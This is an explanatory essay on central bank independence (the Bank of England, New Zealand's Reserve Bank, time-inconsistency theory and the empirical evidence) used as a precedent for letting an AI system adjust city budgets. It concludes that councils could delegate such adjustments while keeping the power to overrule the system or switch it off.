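# Central Bank Independence as a Precedent for Delegating Fast Policy Adjustment to AI

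## What central bank independence is and why it is compared with AI

A central bank is a public institution that issues a country's money and influences the cost of borrowing. The Federal Reserve does this for the United States, the Bank of England for Britain, and the European Central Bank for the countries that use the euro. Central bank independence means that elected politicians write the bank's purpose into law and appoint officials to run it, but give up the power to tell those officials where to set interest rates. The officials usually serve long fixed terms, and politicians can dismiss them only for serious misconduct. At least 78 national constitutions mention the central bank's status, according to *Central Banks* (2025) by the political theorist Jens van 't Klooster. Most of the legal change is recent. *Estimating the Effect of Central Bank Independence on Inflation* (2020) counts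 266 reforms to central banks' statutory independence between 1985 and 2012, 236 of them in developing countries.

Some writers on artificial intelligence have started to treat this arrangement as a model, and others treat it as a warning. Voters already tolerate an unelected committee that changes an important public policy several times a year, so perhaps they could also tolerate an AI system that adjusts other policies.

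### What an interest-rate decision does

Commercial banks create most of the money people use by making loans. When a bank grants a mortgage, it credits the borrower with a new deposit. Banks also hold accounts at the central bank, and the rate that officials vote on is essentially the rate those accounts earn. A bank that can earn 5% there without risk has little reason to lend to a household at 4%, so mortgage and business loan rates tend to rise with the official rate. When borrowing costs more, families put off buying cars and firms put off hiring. This weakens demand, which makes it harder for sellers to raise prices.

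A rate cut has the opposite effects. Van 't Klooster explains that unemployment falls and output rises first, and then prices climb and undo the early gain. He quotes the economist Milton Friedman's conclusion that there is "always a temporary trade-off between inflation and unemployment" and no permanent one. So a government that cuts rates before an election gets the added jobs before the inflation. This is the source of time inconsistency, where a promise that was best to make is no longer best to keep once others have relied on it.

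Inflation responds slowly to changes in interest rates because many borrowers have fixed their mortgage rates for years ahead, firms finish the buildings they have begun, and many employers review pay only once a year. Central bankers commonly expect a rate change to take one to two years to have most of its effect on prices. A committee setting rates today is therefore trying to influence inflation a year or two from now, so it has to work from forecasts.

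The monetary policy committee is the group that votes. The Bank of England's has nine members, and the Federal Reserve's has twelve voting members. Both normally meet eight times a year.

### Who chooses the goal and who chooses the means

In 1994, the economists Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer distinguished between two kinds of central bank independence, and the field still uses their distinction. A central bank with instrument independence chooses the means, such as the interest rate, of pursuing a goal that others have set. A bank with goal independence also chooses the goal.

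The Bank of England is a clear example of instrument independence. The Treasury sets a numerical inflation target, and the Bank's committee decides what interest rate will meet it. Van 't Klooster finds that it is the only major central bank whose government sets its numerical target. The US Congress told the Federal Reserve to pursue "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates" but gave no guidance on what to do when those aims conflict. The Federal Reserve itself decided that stable prices meant 2% inflation. It therefore has some goal independence, within the wording Congress chose.

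Van 't Klooster thinks the distinction between setting goals and choosing the means makes central banks' work look more technical than it is. Officials turn a general aim into something measurable, pick a strategy, set the interest rate at each meeting, and trade in financial markets to keep market rates in line with it. Setting the rate comes closest to a technical search for the best way to reach a fixed goal, but even there the committee knows too little about the economy for its strategy to yield one right answer. Deciding how quickly to bring inflation down, and so how many people lose work, is partly a judgement about whose losses count.

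He also discusses quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys bonds with newly issued money to push down long-term interest rates. By one estimate he cites, the Bank of England's purchases added about £3,000 to the wealth of the poorest tenth of British households and £350,000 on average to that of the richest tenth. The richest tenth held far more to begin with, so these figures do not show that the purchases widened inequality in relative terms, but they do make it hard to call the policy neutral.

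### Disclosure, questions and sanctions

Politicians who give up control over a decision usually ask for accountability in return. The standard analysis, Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", the person or body to which the actor owes an explanation. The actor discloses and justifies what it has done, the forum asks questions and passes judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Disclosure covers data about performance, outcomes and procedures, and often a justification when something has gone wrong (Bovens 2005). *An Interactionist View of Accountability* points out that the consequences can be good or bad for the actor. They must be possible but need not follow every time.

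Accountability depends on each part. A committee that published all its forecasts would be transparent, but it would still be unaccountable if it took no questions, or if it took them every month from legislators who could not act on the answers.

Tony Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, identifies three parts of accountability in central banks. They disclose information through published minutes and press conferences, answer questions in mandatory testimony to legislatures, and face sanctions through appointments, since politicians choose who gets the next term. Rost notes that one part can be weak while the others hold. For example, a bank may explain itself badly and still have to appear before legislators who can replace its leaders.

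None of this settles whether the officials have a right to decide. Competence is skill in making decisions, while legitimacy is the right to make binding ones. Rost calls confusing the two the "expert/boss fallacy", a term from the philosopher David Estlund. A doctor may know better than a patient what the patient should eat, but that doesn't give the doctor the right to control the patient's diet.

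The philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority, which Rost also discusses, partly connects the two. Raz holds that an authority can be legitimate when people who follow it do better at what they already had reason to do. They need not understand its reasoning, but they must be able to check its record. Central banking suits this test unusually well because statistical offices publish inflation figures every month, and anyone can compare them with the target.

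### The argument from speed

Parliaments are slow by design, and a bill can take months to get through committees, parties, debates and votes. The economist Enrico Colombatto writes in *The myths of central bank independence* (GIS Reports) that politicians create autonomous agencies partly to avoid stalemate and get timely decisions.

Two theorists have extended this observation to modern societies in general. William Scheuerman, in *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), argued that in constitutional government legislatures deliberate and look ahead, courts look back, and executives act in the present. When economic life speeds up, statutes go out of date sooner and power shifts towards the executive. Hartmut Rosa, in *Social Acceleration* (published in English in 2013), described technology, social change and the pace of daily life speeding up together. Because democratic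 agreement cannot be sped up much, he argued, politics falls behind the society it is meant to govern.

The need for speed explains why a legislature does not vote on interest rates, but not why an elected minister shouldn't set them. Ministers can act overnight, and in Britain the Chancellor of the Exchequer set rates until 1997. The case for independence also assumes that ministers will misuse a fast instrument. For central banks, the basis for this assumption is time inconsistency. Anyone who wants to hand another fast policy to an unelected decision-maker needs a comparable reason to expect ministers to misuse it.

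### An AI system that adjusts policy to raise wellbeing

A wellbeing-optimizing AI is a system that keeps adjusting a public policy to raise a measure of wellbeing. The usual measure is life satisfaction, people's own rating of their lives in a survey, generally from 0 to 10.

A city could give an AI system control over part of its budget. Each week the system would read the latest survey answers and move money among home visits to frail residents, debt-advice appointments, and more frequent buses. If ratings rose in the districts where it had added debt advice, it would add more and pay for it by running fewer late-night buses. The system would have instrument independence, because the council would choose the goal and the system would choose the means.

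Weekly adjustment is hard because the effects of small changes are difficult to detect. Suppose 2,000 residents answer each week. Individual ratings typically have a standard deviation of about two points, so chance would move the weekly average by around 0.045 points (2 divided by the square root of 2,000). A few extra buses would probably move it by less. The system would have to pool many weeks of answers to detect the effect, so, like a monetary policy committee, it would have to act well before it could see results.

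The economist Maximilian Kasy (2024) argues in *The Political Economy of AI* that AI systems produce winners and losers because they maximize a single measurable objective while the people they affect have different ones. A citywide average shows neither the tenant who gets out of debt nor the night-shift worker who loses the last bus.

### Who has made the comparison

The full argument, from independent central banks to a wellbeing-optimizing AI, has no well-known advocate. Its pieces lie scattered across writers with different purposes.

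Rost comes closest to making this comparison directly. He calls central banks the most developed institutional model for delegating authority to people with more expertise than their overseers, and he uses them as a baseline in a six-part framework for judging a hypothetical superintelligent authority, though he does not recommend creating one. He argues that legislators can still judge a central banker's work with help from staff economists, and that the model fails once overseers lose that ability.

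Henrik Skaug Sætra comes closest to defending the idea in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (2020). He imagines a "magical decision box" that beats human experts at reaching whatever goals it receives, though nobody can work out how. Citizens would settle the fundamental values, and the AI would find the policies and keep updating them as behaviour and preferences changed. His small-scale example is a set of speed limits and traffic lights that respond to conditions. His requirements include a human council to supervise the system and a way to fall back on human decisions. Most of his argument depends on his starting assumption that the AI makes better policy than people do. He compares the AI to independent agencies in general and pays no particular attention to central banks.

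*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) also uses administrative agencies as a model, in its case for AI systems that would help govern other AI systems. Courts often cannot tell whether an agency decided correctly, but they can check that it gave reasons and considered the evidence, and the paper proposes holding AI to the same requirements. A chapter in the survey volume *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares rule by human experts with AI-based decisions. Both promise efficiency, but the chapter raises the concern that AI makes public decisions harder to question.

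Others have linked central banks and AI in different ways. *The power of persuading*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes a "Central Bank of Algorithms", an independent body that would supervise AI companies and steer them towards objectives set by governments. The research firm Macro Hive has suggested letting AI run monetary policy, calling it "the ultimate independent central bank", though in a series of deliberately far-fetched predictions for investors. A column on VoxEU, a website for economists, warns that as an AI central banker earned trust, its human colleagues would stop maintaining alternatives, and by the time a crisis came, switching it off might endanger critical systems.

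### Three claims inside the precedent

Anyone who cites central banks to support a wellbeing-optimizing AI relies on three claims: that societies already delegate fast policy adjustment, that this delegation is accountable, and that people accept it as democratic.

Central banks are a precedent for delegating fast policy adjustment, but their eight meetings a year are fast only by the standards of a parliament, not of software. The city system would make 52 rounds of changes a year, with nobody debating each one. The fact that this delegation exists is also weaker evidence for extending it to AI than its success would be. Economists expected independence to lower inflation, but *Estimating the Effect of Central Bank Independence on Inflation* describes the empirical support as still controversial.

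Colombatto disagrees with Rost about accountability. He writes for GIS Reports that central bankers have virtually none because they face no meaningful sanction for overstepping their statutes or missing their goals. He overstates the case if accountability includes disclosing information and answering questions, which central banks do. But he has a point about sanctions. Appointment decisions work slowly as a penalty, and the long terms that protect officials from political pressure also protect them from the consequences of failure, so more insulation means weaker sanctions.

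Public acceptance is the hardest of the claims to interpret. Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* lists central banks among the institutions that have taught citizens to leave complex questions to others, and warns that AI would deepen the habit. If that is right, the public's silence about interest rates shows resignation as much as consent. Van 't Klooster, in *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy*, gives a better reason to call the arrangement democratic. He argues that a government may hand political choices to unelected experts when doing so serves its own ultimate aims. How much discretion the experts get is then also a democratic decision. A legislature that delegates has to show that decisions improve by enough to make up for the control it loses. He concedes that neither the improvement nor the loss of control is easy to measure, and central banks' own researchers,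 who are reluctant to challenge independence, have written most of the literature.

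## New Zealand and the case for taking interest rates away from politicians

New Zealand's politicians gave up control of interest rates in 1989, after prices had risen by around 10 to 15% a year for a long time. The main problem was that several governments had raised interest rates to slow inflation, disliked the effect on output and jobs, and reversed course before the policy had worked. McDermott and Williams (2018), in *Inflation Targeting in New Zealand*, recount this history from within the country's central bank, the Reserve Bank of New Zealand. The Bank had almost no independence until 1989, and a 1973 law required it to "give effect to the monetary policy of the Government".

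A Labour government took office in July 1984 with inflation as one of its top priorities. Two years later its finance minister, Roger Douglas, asked officials for a system that would leave politicians less room to interfere in monetary policy. According to *Legislating for independence*, an entry in Te Ara, the country's official encyclopedia, the Treasury tended to see the Reserve Bank as one more state-owned enterprise, like the railways. The Bank wanted more autonomy so that it could resist ministers. West Germany's Bundesbank had shown that an independent central bank could hold inflation down, but it answered to almost nobody, and New Zealand's reformers wanted every public body to answer to someone.

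### One target and one person to blame

The Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act came into force in February 1990. It gave the Bank one main objective, stable prices, replacing a list that had included production, trade and full employment. The Act left the numerical target to the finance minister and the Bank's governor, who had to agree on it publicly in a document called the Policy Targets Agreement. The first agreement, in March 1990, committed the Bank to reducing inflation to between 0 and 2% by 1992, according to the Bank's own history.

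The governor alone set policy and took responsibility for it. He had to publish regular statements explaining his decisions, which went before Parliament, and a board appointed by the minister monitored him. He could lose his job for "inadequate performance". Don Brash, the first governor to work under the Act, was surprised that the agreement would bind him personally and not the Bank. He later recalled the minister explaining that nobody could dismiss a whole bank, "but we sure as hell can fire you".

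Ministers also kept the power to direct the Bank to pursue a different economic objective, but only by a formal order that the government had to publish. The drafters had wartime and similar emergencies in mind, and by 2018 no government had used the power.

Inflation was inside the target by 1991 and stayed there until June 1995, when bad weather raised fruit and vegetable prices and pushed inflation to 2.2%. For the next few years it remained at or slightly above the top of the range. Brash kept his job as governor, and in 1996 a new coalition government widened the range to 0 to 3%.

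The agreements also excused the Bank for misses caused by shocks outside its control, and the Bank itself calculated how much of any miss those shocks explained. McDermott and Williams admit that deciding what to count became harder over time, and that critics could have accused the Bank of adjusting the sums to suit itself. Even an honest official has an obvious conflict of interest when responsible for both meeting a measured target and calculating the allowances for missing it.

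The Act may not have caused the fall in inflation. The government that passed it had already floated the currency and begun to cover its deficit by selling debt to private investors. A government so determined to lower inflation might have succeeded under the old law.

### The goal stayed political

Ministers and governors signed 13 of these agreements between 1990 and 2017. In 2002 they raised the bottom of the range, making it 1 to 3%, and in 2012 they told the Bank to concentrate on the 2% midpoint. The Bank's researchers found that people's long-run expectations of inflation rose as soon as the 2002 change took effect.

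A larger change came in 2018. On 26 March, Grant Robertson, finance minister in the new Labour-led government, and Adrian Orr, the incoming governor, agreed that the Bank would support employment as well as stable prices. The new goal became law the next year, when a seven-member monetary policy committee also replaced the single decision-maker. The employment goal had no numerical target. McDermott and Williams defend this because no single indicator captures employment. The unemployment rate, for instance, falls both when people find work and when they give up looking.

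Then inflation rose above the target range in June 2021 and stayed there. Two opposition parties, National and ACT, blamed the double goal and promised to remove it. After they won the 2023 election, the New Zealand Treasury's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2023) compared three ways of doing so. Parliament could amend the law, the minister could issue new instructions under the existing law that ranked prices above jobs, or the government could use the override, which by then allowed it to suspend the employment goal for up to 12 months.

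The Treasury preferred new instructions because it thought frequent changes to the law would weaken confidence in the Bank. It also reported that the employment goal had made no material difference to rate decisions, because when inflation was high, employment was also above its sustainable level, so both goals supported the same decisions. It strongly advised against using the override. Commercial bankers had told officials that markets could react badly, seeing its use as a sign that ministers might easily use it again.

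The government went ahead with the law anyway, and the *Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Economic Objective) Amendment Act 2023* received assent on 19 December 2023. In a reply to a public information request, the Reserve Bank explained that ministers removed the employment goal and, at the same time, added "employment" to the list of things the committee should avoid destabilizing unnecessarily.

The Bank's mandate was still disputed in the November 2026 election, when Labour campaigned on restoring the double goal, according to *Election race stokes investor fears on policy backflips* in the Otago Daily Times. The article also reported a warning from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that changing the mandate often would damage the Bank's credibility. The governing coalition finished one seat short of a majority, and the parties were still negotiating on 27 November, according to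 *Parties to negotiate after no one wins majority in New Zealand election* (2026).

Ten days before that election, inflation was heading for 4.4% and most economists expected a rate rise. The committee voted four to three to hold the rate at 2.75%, according to The Business Times' *New Zealand central bank unexpectedly held rates, signals likely hikes*. The members disagreed about timing and risk. If a finance minister had made the same decision then, few voters would have believed that it had nothing to do with the election.

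### Why a well-meaning government breaks its promise

The case for central bank independence rests partly on mistrust of ministers, but economists also have an argument that holds when ministers are honest and competent, which they found only in 1977. Until then, as Fischer (1988) describes, discretion seemed better than a binding rule, because a sensible policymaker could follow a good rule voluntarily and still depart from it when circumstances changed.

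*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), part of the work that won the pair a Nobel Prize in 2004, supplied the missing step in the argument. Suppose it is best that nobody builds on a flood plain, but that once families live there, it is best to protect them with dams and levees. The government can announce that it will never build levees, but everyone knows it will relent when there are houses to save. So people build the houses, and the government then builds the levees. Patents pose a similar problem. Once someone has invented a drug, the public gains if any firm may copy it, but a government that cancelled patents whenever this was true would soon see few new inventions.

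Inflation has the same structure. Workers and firms agree on wages in advance, using a guess about how fast prices will rise. If prices then rise faster than they guessed, labour turns out cheap for employers, who hire more people and produce more. In symbols:

y = y* + a(p − e)

Here y is output, y* is its normal level, p is inflation, and e is the inflation people expected when they set wages. The number a measures how much extra output unexpected inflation produces. Only unexpected inflation affects output, so if people expect 5% inflation and get 5%, output stays at its normal level.

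The government dislikes inflation and would like output to be higher than normal by an amount k. Wanting this need not be foolish. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, point out that income taxes and unemployment benefits discourage some work, so that normal employment is lower than would be best for society. The government's loss, which it wants to make as small as possible, is:

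L = ½[p² + b(y − y* − k)²]

The number b is the weight it gives to output compared with inflation. The best inflation rate in this formula is zero, though p can also stand for the distance from a 2% target.

By the time the government acts, people have already signed their wage contracts, so it treats e as fixed. A little more inflation adds p to the loss and takes away ab(k − a(p − e)) by raising output. The government keeps going until the two are equal:

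p = ab(k − a(p − e))

People know what the government wants and can work out what it will do, so the inflation they expect, e, equals the inflation it chooses, p. The term a(p − e) drops out, leaving p = abk. Output is y*, where it would have been anyway.

With a = 1, b = 0.5 and k = 4, suppose the government promises zero inflation and everybody believes it. Keeping the promise gives a loss of ½ × 0.5 × 16, which is 4. Once contracts are signed, the government can cut the loss to 2.67 by breaking its promise and choosing inflation of 1.33%, which raises output by 1.33%. Next time people expect 1.33%, and the government's best choice is then 1.78%. Inflation keeps rising this way until it settles at 2%, where the government no longer gains by raising inflation above what people expect. Output is back to normal and the loss is ½(4 + 8), or 6. Everybody is worse off than if the government had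 kept its promise, even though at each step it made the best choice given what people expected.

This result is stronger than the familiar complaint about rate cuts before elections, because Kydland and Prescott assume that society agrees on its goals and that policymakers know what their actions will do. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the problem appears even in a society of identical households with no conflicting interests. Electing better people would not solve it, because they would still lack a credible commitment, some way to make the promise hard to break.

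Kydland and Prescott criticized the use of optimal control theory in economic planning. Engineers use the theory to steer a system by choosing the best move at each moment given the system's current state. This works on a rocket because the rocket does not guess what the engineers will do next. People do guess what planners will do next, so "economic planning is not a game against nature". An AI system that reallocated a city's budget every week by choosing the best move given the current state would be using the method Kydland and Prescott criticized.

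The argument has two weak points. Kydland and Prescott concede that optimal control would suit the problem if people formed expectations mechanically from past prices, though they add that their objection holds even if people can predict policy only partly. The argument also depends on k being above zero. Alan Blinder, an economist and vice-chair of the Federal Reserve in the mid-1990s, wrote in *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* (1998) that his colleagues there did not try to push unemployment below its normal level. If so, k is zero, abk is also zero, and there is no problem to solve. But the law already protected those officials from politicians, so his evidence is equally consistent with the problem never having existed and with independence having solved it.

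Concern for its reputation might also keep a government honest. In the example, a government that breaks a trusted promise gains 1.33 this year but loses 2 next year if people then expect 2% inflation. Keeping the promise is therefore worthwhile only if the government cares about next year at least two-thirds as much as this year, and a government that expects to lose office may not. Barro and Gordon studied reputation in a companion article, using a slightly different loss, and found that it leaves inflation lower than under full discretion but higher than under the ideal rule.

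### Rogoff's banker and Walsh's contract

Governments that cannot keep the promise themselves can hand the decision to someone who will. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a "conservative" central banker, one who dislikes inflation more than the public does and so has a smaller b. Since inflation settles at abk, a banker with half the public's b delivers half the inflation.

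The drawback is a weaker response to bad luck. Suppose that in half of all years something like a drought cuts output by 3%, and in the other half good fortune adds 3%. The central bank sees this after people have set their wages, so it can still steady output by letting inflation rise in a bad year and fall in a good one. A banker who cares little about output will do little of this. The table uses the same values as before and compares the arrangements by the public's average loss over good and bad years.

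| Who sets interest rates | Weight on output (b) | Average inflation | Output in a bad year | Average loss to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government, free to choose | 0.5 | 2% | 2.0% below normal | 7.50 |
| Rogoff's conservative banker | 0.25 | 1% | 2.4% below normal | 6.12 |
| A banker who ignores output | 0 | 0% | 3.0% below normal | 6.25 |
| A banker with the public's weight and a penalty for inflation | 0.5 | 0% | 2.0% below normal | 5.50 |

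The banker who ignores output eliminates the extra inflation but still does slightly worse than the moderate one, because the public bears the full loss of output in every drought. Rogoff concluded that the best banker is more conservative than the public but still gives some weight to output.

The last row shows a proposal by another economist, Carl Walsh, who argued in 1995 that the government could give the banker a contract with a penalty for each point of inflation. Here a penalty of 2 per point (the value of abk) exactly cancels the temptation. Because the banker shares the public's preferences, the banker is still as willing as anyone to soften the impact of a drought. Walsh also asked whether New Zealand's Act amounted to such a contract, and concluded that the threat of dismissal could have much the same effect.

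Pohoață, Diaconașu and Negru (2023), in *The independence of Central Banks, a reductio ad impossibile*, think the conservative banker and Walsh's contract are both fantasies. They call the conservative banker the "Prince Charming" of banking science and object that economics should not rest on the character of one incorruptible person. They say "no one has seen" a contract like Walsh's, and argue that any real agreement between a government and its central bank leaves most things open, so the bank fills the gaps as it likes. New Zealand came closer to a real contract than they allow, because it published an inflation target and the governor could lose his job for missing it. Their point about gaps still holds, though, since the Bank calculated its own allowances.

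New Zealand also learned from mistakes in how it responded to economic shocks. By the mid-1990s the Bank had concluded that holding inflation inside a range only two percentage points wide made output swing too much. In 1997 it began to steer by a Monetary Conditions Index, a weighted sum of the exchange rate and the short-term interest rate. The Asian financial crisis and two summers of drought then hit the economy, and McDermott and Williams accept that steering by the index probably deepened the fall in output. The Bank dropped it in March 1999. By 2008 the Bank had more credibility, and it cut its main rate by 5.75 percentage points between that June and June 2009, although oil prices had driven inflation well above the target. Long-term inflation expectations stayed inside the range.

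An override can also soften the trade-off. Susanne Lohmann showed in a 1992 article that a government does best with a conservative central banker whom it can overrule at a penalty. The penalty deters politicians in ordinary years, but they accept it in a disaster. New Zealand's published order works roughly this way. The Treasury's 2023 warning about the market reaction was, in effect, an estimate of the penalty.

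### What happened in countries that tried it

The theory predicts that countries with more independent central banks will have lower inflation and no less output. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers tested this in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), using data from 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. On their independence scale, which ran up to 4, Germany and Switzerland scored 4 and averaged about 3% inflation. New Zealand, still under its old law, had the lowest score, 1, and averaged 7.6%. Spain scored 1.5 and averaged 8.5%. Independence showed no relation to growth or unemployment, so low inflation seemed to come without any loss of output or jobs.

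Sixteen countries is a small sample, and rich countries tend to obey their own statutes. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), by Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti, coded 16 features of central bank law in 72 countries from 1950 to 1989, such as how long the governor serves, who can dismiss the governor, and whether the bank must lend to the government. More legal independence went with lower inflation in the industrial countries but not in the developing ones, where a cruder measure, how often governors lost their jobs, tracked inflation better. A statute gives little protection where presidents ignore it, as in Turkey, which went through three governors between 2019 and 2021.

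Adam Posen raised the most damaging objection in articles published in 1993 and 1995. Powerful groups that oppose inflation press both for an independent central bank and for low inflation directly, so the two appear together even if the law has no effect. Posen focused mainly on the financial industry, and when he added a measure of its political opposition to inflation, independence no longer helped predict inflation rates. A broader version of the argument emphasizes public opposition to inflation, particularly among Germans, whose parents and grandparents lived through the hyperinflation of 1923. New Zealand fits Posen's argument fairly well, because the government that passed the Act had already decided to bring inflation down.

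Later researchers have used bigger samples but have not settled whether central bank independence lowers inflation. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan (2010) examined more than 100 countries between 1980 and 2005 and found a significant effect in only a minority of them. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020) studied up to 118 developing countries between 1980 and 2013 and found that greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation, more strongly in democracies. Luis Jácome and Samuel Pienknagura, at the International Monetary Fund, reached a similar result in 2022 using about a century of laws in 17 Latin American countries.

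*Estimating the Effect of Central Bank Independence on Inflation* addressed Posen's kind of worry most directly, using a statistical method that tries to separate the effect of independence from the conditions that lead countries to adopt it. With data on 60 countries from 1998 to 2010, it found no strong support for the claim that years of independence lower inflation. However, inflation was low in most places during that period, whatever the law, so independence had little room to lower it further.

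Together, the studies make it likely that independence helps control inflation where governments respect it and where inflation has been a serious problem. They do not show that a law can create political opposition to inflation where there is none. Independence does not guarantee low inflation either, as New Zealand's experience after 2021 showed. The evidence on its drawbacks is clearer, and few researchers have found that independence reduces employment or growth in the long run.

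### Speed needs delegation, and commitment needs insulation

The case for central bank independence never depended on speed, because ministers can change interest rates as quickly as a committee can. In Kydland and Prescott's model, the government's ability to act quickly is part of the problem, since it can always act after people have signed their contracts.

Delegating a decision is therefore separate from insulating the people who make it, which means protecting them from instruction and dismissal. A city lets traffic engineers retime its signals throughout the day because the work has to be done quickly, but that need for speed is no reason to insulate them. The council can overrule them the next day, and nobody proposes giving them fixed terms so that they can resist the mayor.

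A council that wanted an AI system to adjust its budget every week could treat it the same way, delegating the adjustments but keeping the right to reverse any of them, change the goal, or switch the system off. Keeping these powers would not slow the adjustments. Supporters who also wanted to protect the system from the council, as New Zealand protected its governor, would need to show that people rely on a promise that elected politicians would be tempted to break.

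Some wellbeing policies do involve such promises. Suppose a hospital cleaner sells her car because the city runs a late-night bus. A year later, figures show that spending the money on debt advice would raise average life satisfaction more, so cancelling the bus looks like the best move, even though she no longer has a car. If people expect this, they will keep their cars, the bus will run half empty, and the city will have wasted its money. Home visits to frail residents raise the problem much less, because few people make costly plans around them years ahead.

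But in the bus example the AI system itself breaks the promise, so insulating it from the council would protect the wrong party. The solution would be a rule that binds the system, such as two years' notice before it withdraws a route, but such a rule would make it slower. Rogoff's solution worked because his banker had different preferences from the public. In the worked example, an AI system that shared the public's preferences exactly and chose the best action every week would arrive at 2% inflation and a loss of 6.

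Politicians also gave up unusually little by handing over interest rates. If output returns to normal whatever the central bank does, ministers who surrender the rate lose only the power to cause temporary booms. A city budget has no normal level to return to. When money moves from buses to debt advice, some residents gain and others lose for as long as it stays there, so a council that insulated the system from political control would give up a lasting power to decide who gains and who loses.

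## How the Bank of England's rate-setters answer for their decisions

New Zealand gave one governor a numerical target and could dismiss him for missing it. Britain put a committee in charge of interest rates. Its members face no such threat, but they are held accountable by having to explain their decisions in public, often and in detail. Gordon Brown announced the change in May 1997, within a week of becoming Chancellor of the Exchequer, and Parliament wrote it into law the following year.

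For example, on 4 November 2026 the committee raised Bank Rate, Britain's official interest rate, from 3.75% to 4%.

### From the remit to the vote

The *Bank of England Act 1998* requires the Bank to keep prices stable and, "subject to that", to support the government's economic policy, including its aims for growth and employment. The Act leaves it to the Treasury to define stable prices, which it must do at least once a year, according to HM Treasury's *HMT monetary policy remit*. In October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, kept the definition at 2% consumer price inflation, as ABC Money's *Healey keeps Bank of England's 2% inflation target* (2026) reported. The target is symmetric, so inflation of 1% misses it as much as inflation of 3%. Chancellors can change the target. In 2003 Brown replaced a target of 2.5% on an older price index with 2% on the current one.

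The remit gives the committee more discretion than its 2% target suggests. Healey asked for inflation to return to 2% "in the medium term" and gave no date. ABC Money also quotes the Bank's view that the remit allows almost complete discretion when inflation is close to target and shocks are small. Alan Taylor, one of the nine members, explains in *Getting the right directions* that the government rewrote the remit in 2013 to acknowledge that bringing inflation back to target quickly can make output swing more. The government left the committee to judge how to balance the two.

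Ministers choose most of the Bank of England's rate-setters: the governor, three deputy governors and four outside experts. The Bank appoints only its chief economist. The outside experts can serve up to two three-year terms. A Treasury official may attend and speak at meetings but cannot vote, according to the Bank's summary of the Act.

In the days before a decision, the Bank's economists brief the members on new data, and its regional agents report what local firms have told them. The members argue over several meetings, vote on a Wednesday and announce the result the next day. In September 2026 only three members wanted a rate rise. By November all nine did, Popowicz (2026) reported in *Bank of England makes first rate hike since 2023*. Eight voted for 4% and Catherine Mann voted for 4.25%, according to Financial News' *Bank of England lifts Bank Rate to 4%* (2026).

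The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), published with the decision, explains the change. In July the committee had judged that a weak economy would stop firms and workers from passing on higher energy costs through prices and wages. Energy prices then rose further, and the economy held up better than expected. The members still found little sign that energy costs were spreading to other prices, but they thought enough pressure was building to justify acting early. They expected inflation, which was 3.5% in September, to reach about 5% by the middle of 2027. Outsiders can challenge the decision because the committee stated what it assumed in July and which evidence changed its mind.

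Until 2015 the public had to wait two weeks after each decision for the minutes. Kevin Warsh, a former Federal Reserve governor, reviewed the Bank's practices in 2014, and since August 2015 the Bank has published the decision, the minutes and each member's vote together. Each member now also publishes a short statement. Danske Bank's *Bank of England* (2026) used the November statements to show that members who had voted the same way disagreed about what to do next.

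Named votes create a record that people can check later, but a single vote is easy to misread, and it takes years of votes to separate a member's skill from luck. In February 2026 the committee held the rate at 3.75% by five votes to four. The four who wanted a cut feared that inflation would fall too low, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England holds rates after narrow 5-4 vote, signals reduction ahead* (2026), and the Bank's staff were forecasting a dip to 1.7%. Within about a month, war in the Middle East was driving up energy prices. One more vote for a cut would have lowered interest rates just before a new burst of inflation, but none of the nine had predicted the war, so that meeting is weak evidence of any member's judgement.

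### Letters and hearings

If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the 2% target, the governor must write an open letter to the Chancellor. According to HM Treasury's *Open Letters* (2025), the governor must explain why inflation has moved, what the committee is doing about it, how long the return to target should take, how the committee has weighed inflation against output, and how all this meets the government's objectives. If inflation is still outside the range three months later, the governor must write again.

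In April 2026 statisticians reported that inflation had reached 3.3% in March, so the governor, Andrew Bailey, had to write to the Chancellor. He sent the letter on 30 April. HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026), the Chancellor's reply, has the same date and repeats the Bank's forecast that inflation would average 3.1% in the second quarter and 3.3% in the third. The third-quarter forecast was close. Inflation was 2.9% in July, 3.1% in August and 3.5% in September, according to cash.ch's *Britische Inflation steigt überraschend stark auf 3,5 Prozent*, an average of about 3.2%. Treasury officials probably saw the letter in advance; otherwise, a same-day reply would have left little time for independent checking.

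The letters have become common. In 1998 the economist Charlie Bean estimated that inflation would miss its target by enough to require a letter perhaps 40 to 60% of the time, but the Bank did not have to write the first until 2007, as ABC Money's *Bank of England tells MPs independence should stay but machinery can improve* (2026) recounts. Bailey wrote every three months from September 2021 to March 2024, and five more times between June 2025 and September 2026. He did not have to send one with the November decision because less than three months had passed since the last.

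After each quarterly report, the governor and a few colleagues answer questions from the Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs. Later in November Bailey told the committee that the forecast of 5% might prove too pessimistic, because oil prices had fallen by about 10% since the Bank made it. Without that fall, he added, another rate rise would have been more likely than not, according to LBC's *Inflation peak will be lower if energy prices stay at recent levels*. The MPs' questions had given them a condition they could compare with the next vote.

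The Treasury Committee cannot change the interest rate or dismiss anyone, but its criticism can damage a career. In March 2017 it reported that Charlotte Hogg, a new deputy governor, fell short of the standards the job required, after she had failed to declare that her brother held a senior post at Barclays, which the Bank of England supervises. She resigned the same day. Her failure to disclose this was far easier to prove than a bad interest-rate decision would be.

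### Who can overrule the committee

The Treasury has had a general power to direct the Bank in the public interest since 1946, but the Bank of England Act 1998 excluded monetary policy from that power. *Executive Override of Central Banks* (2020) lists four Treasury powers of direction over the Bank, including one for monetary policy in emergencies.

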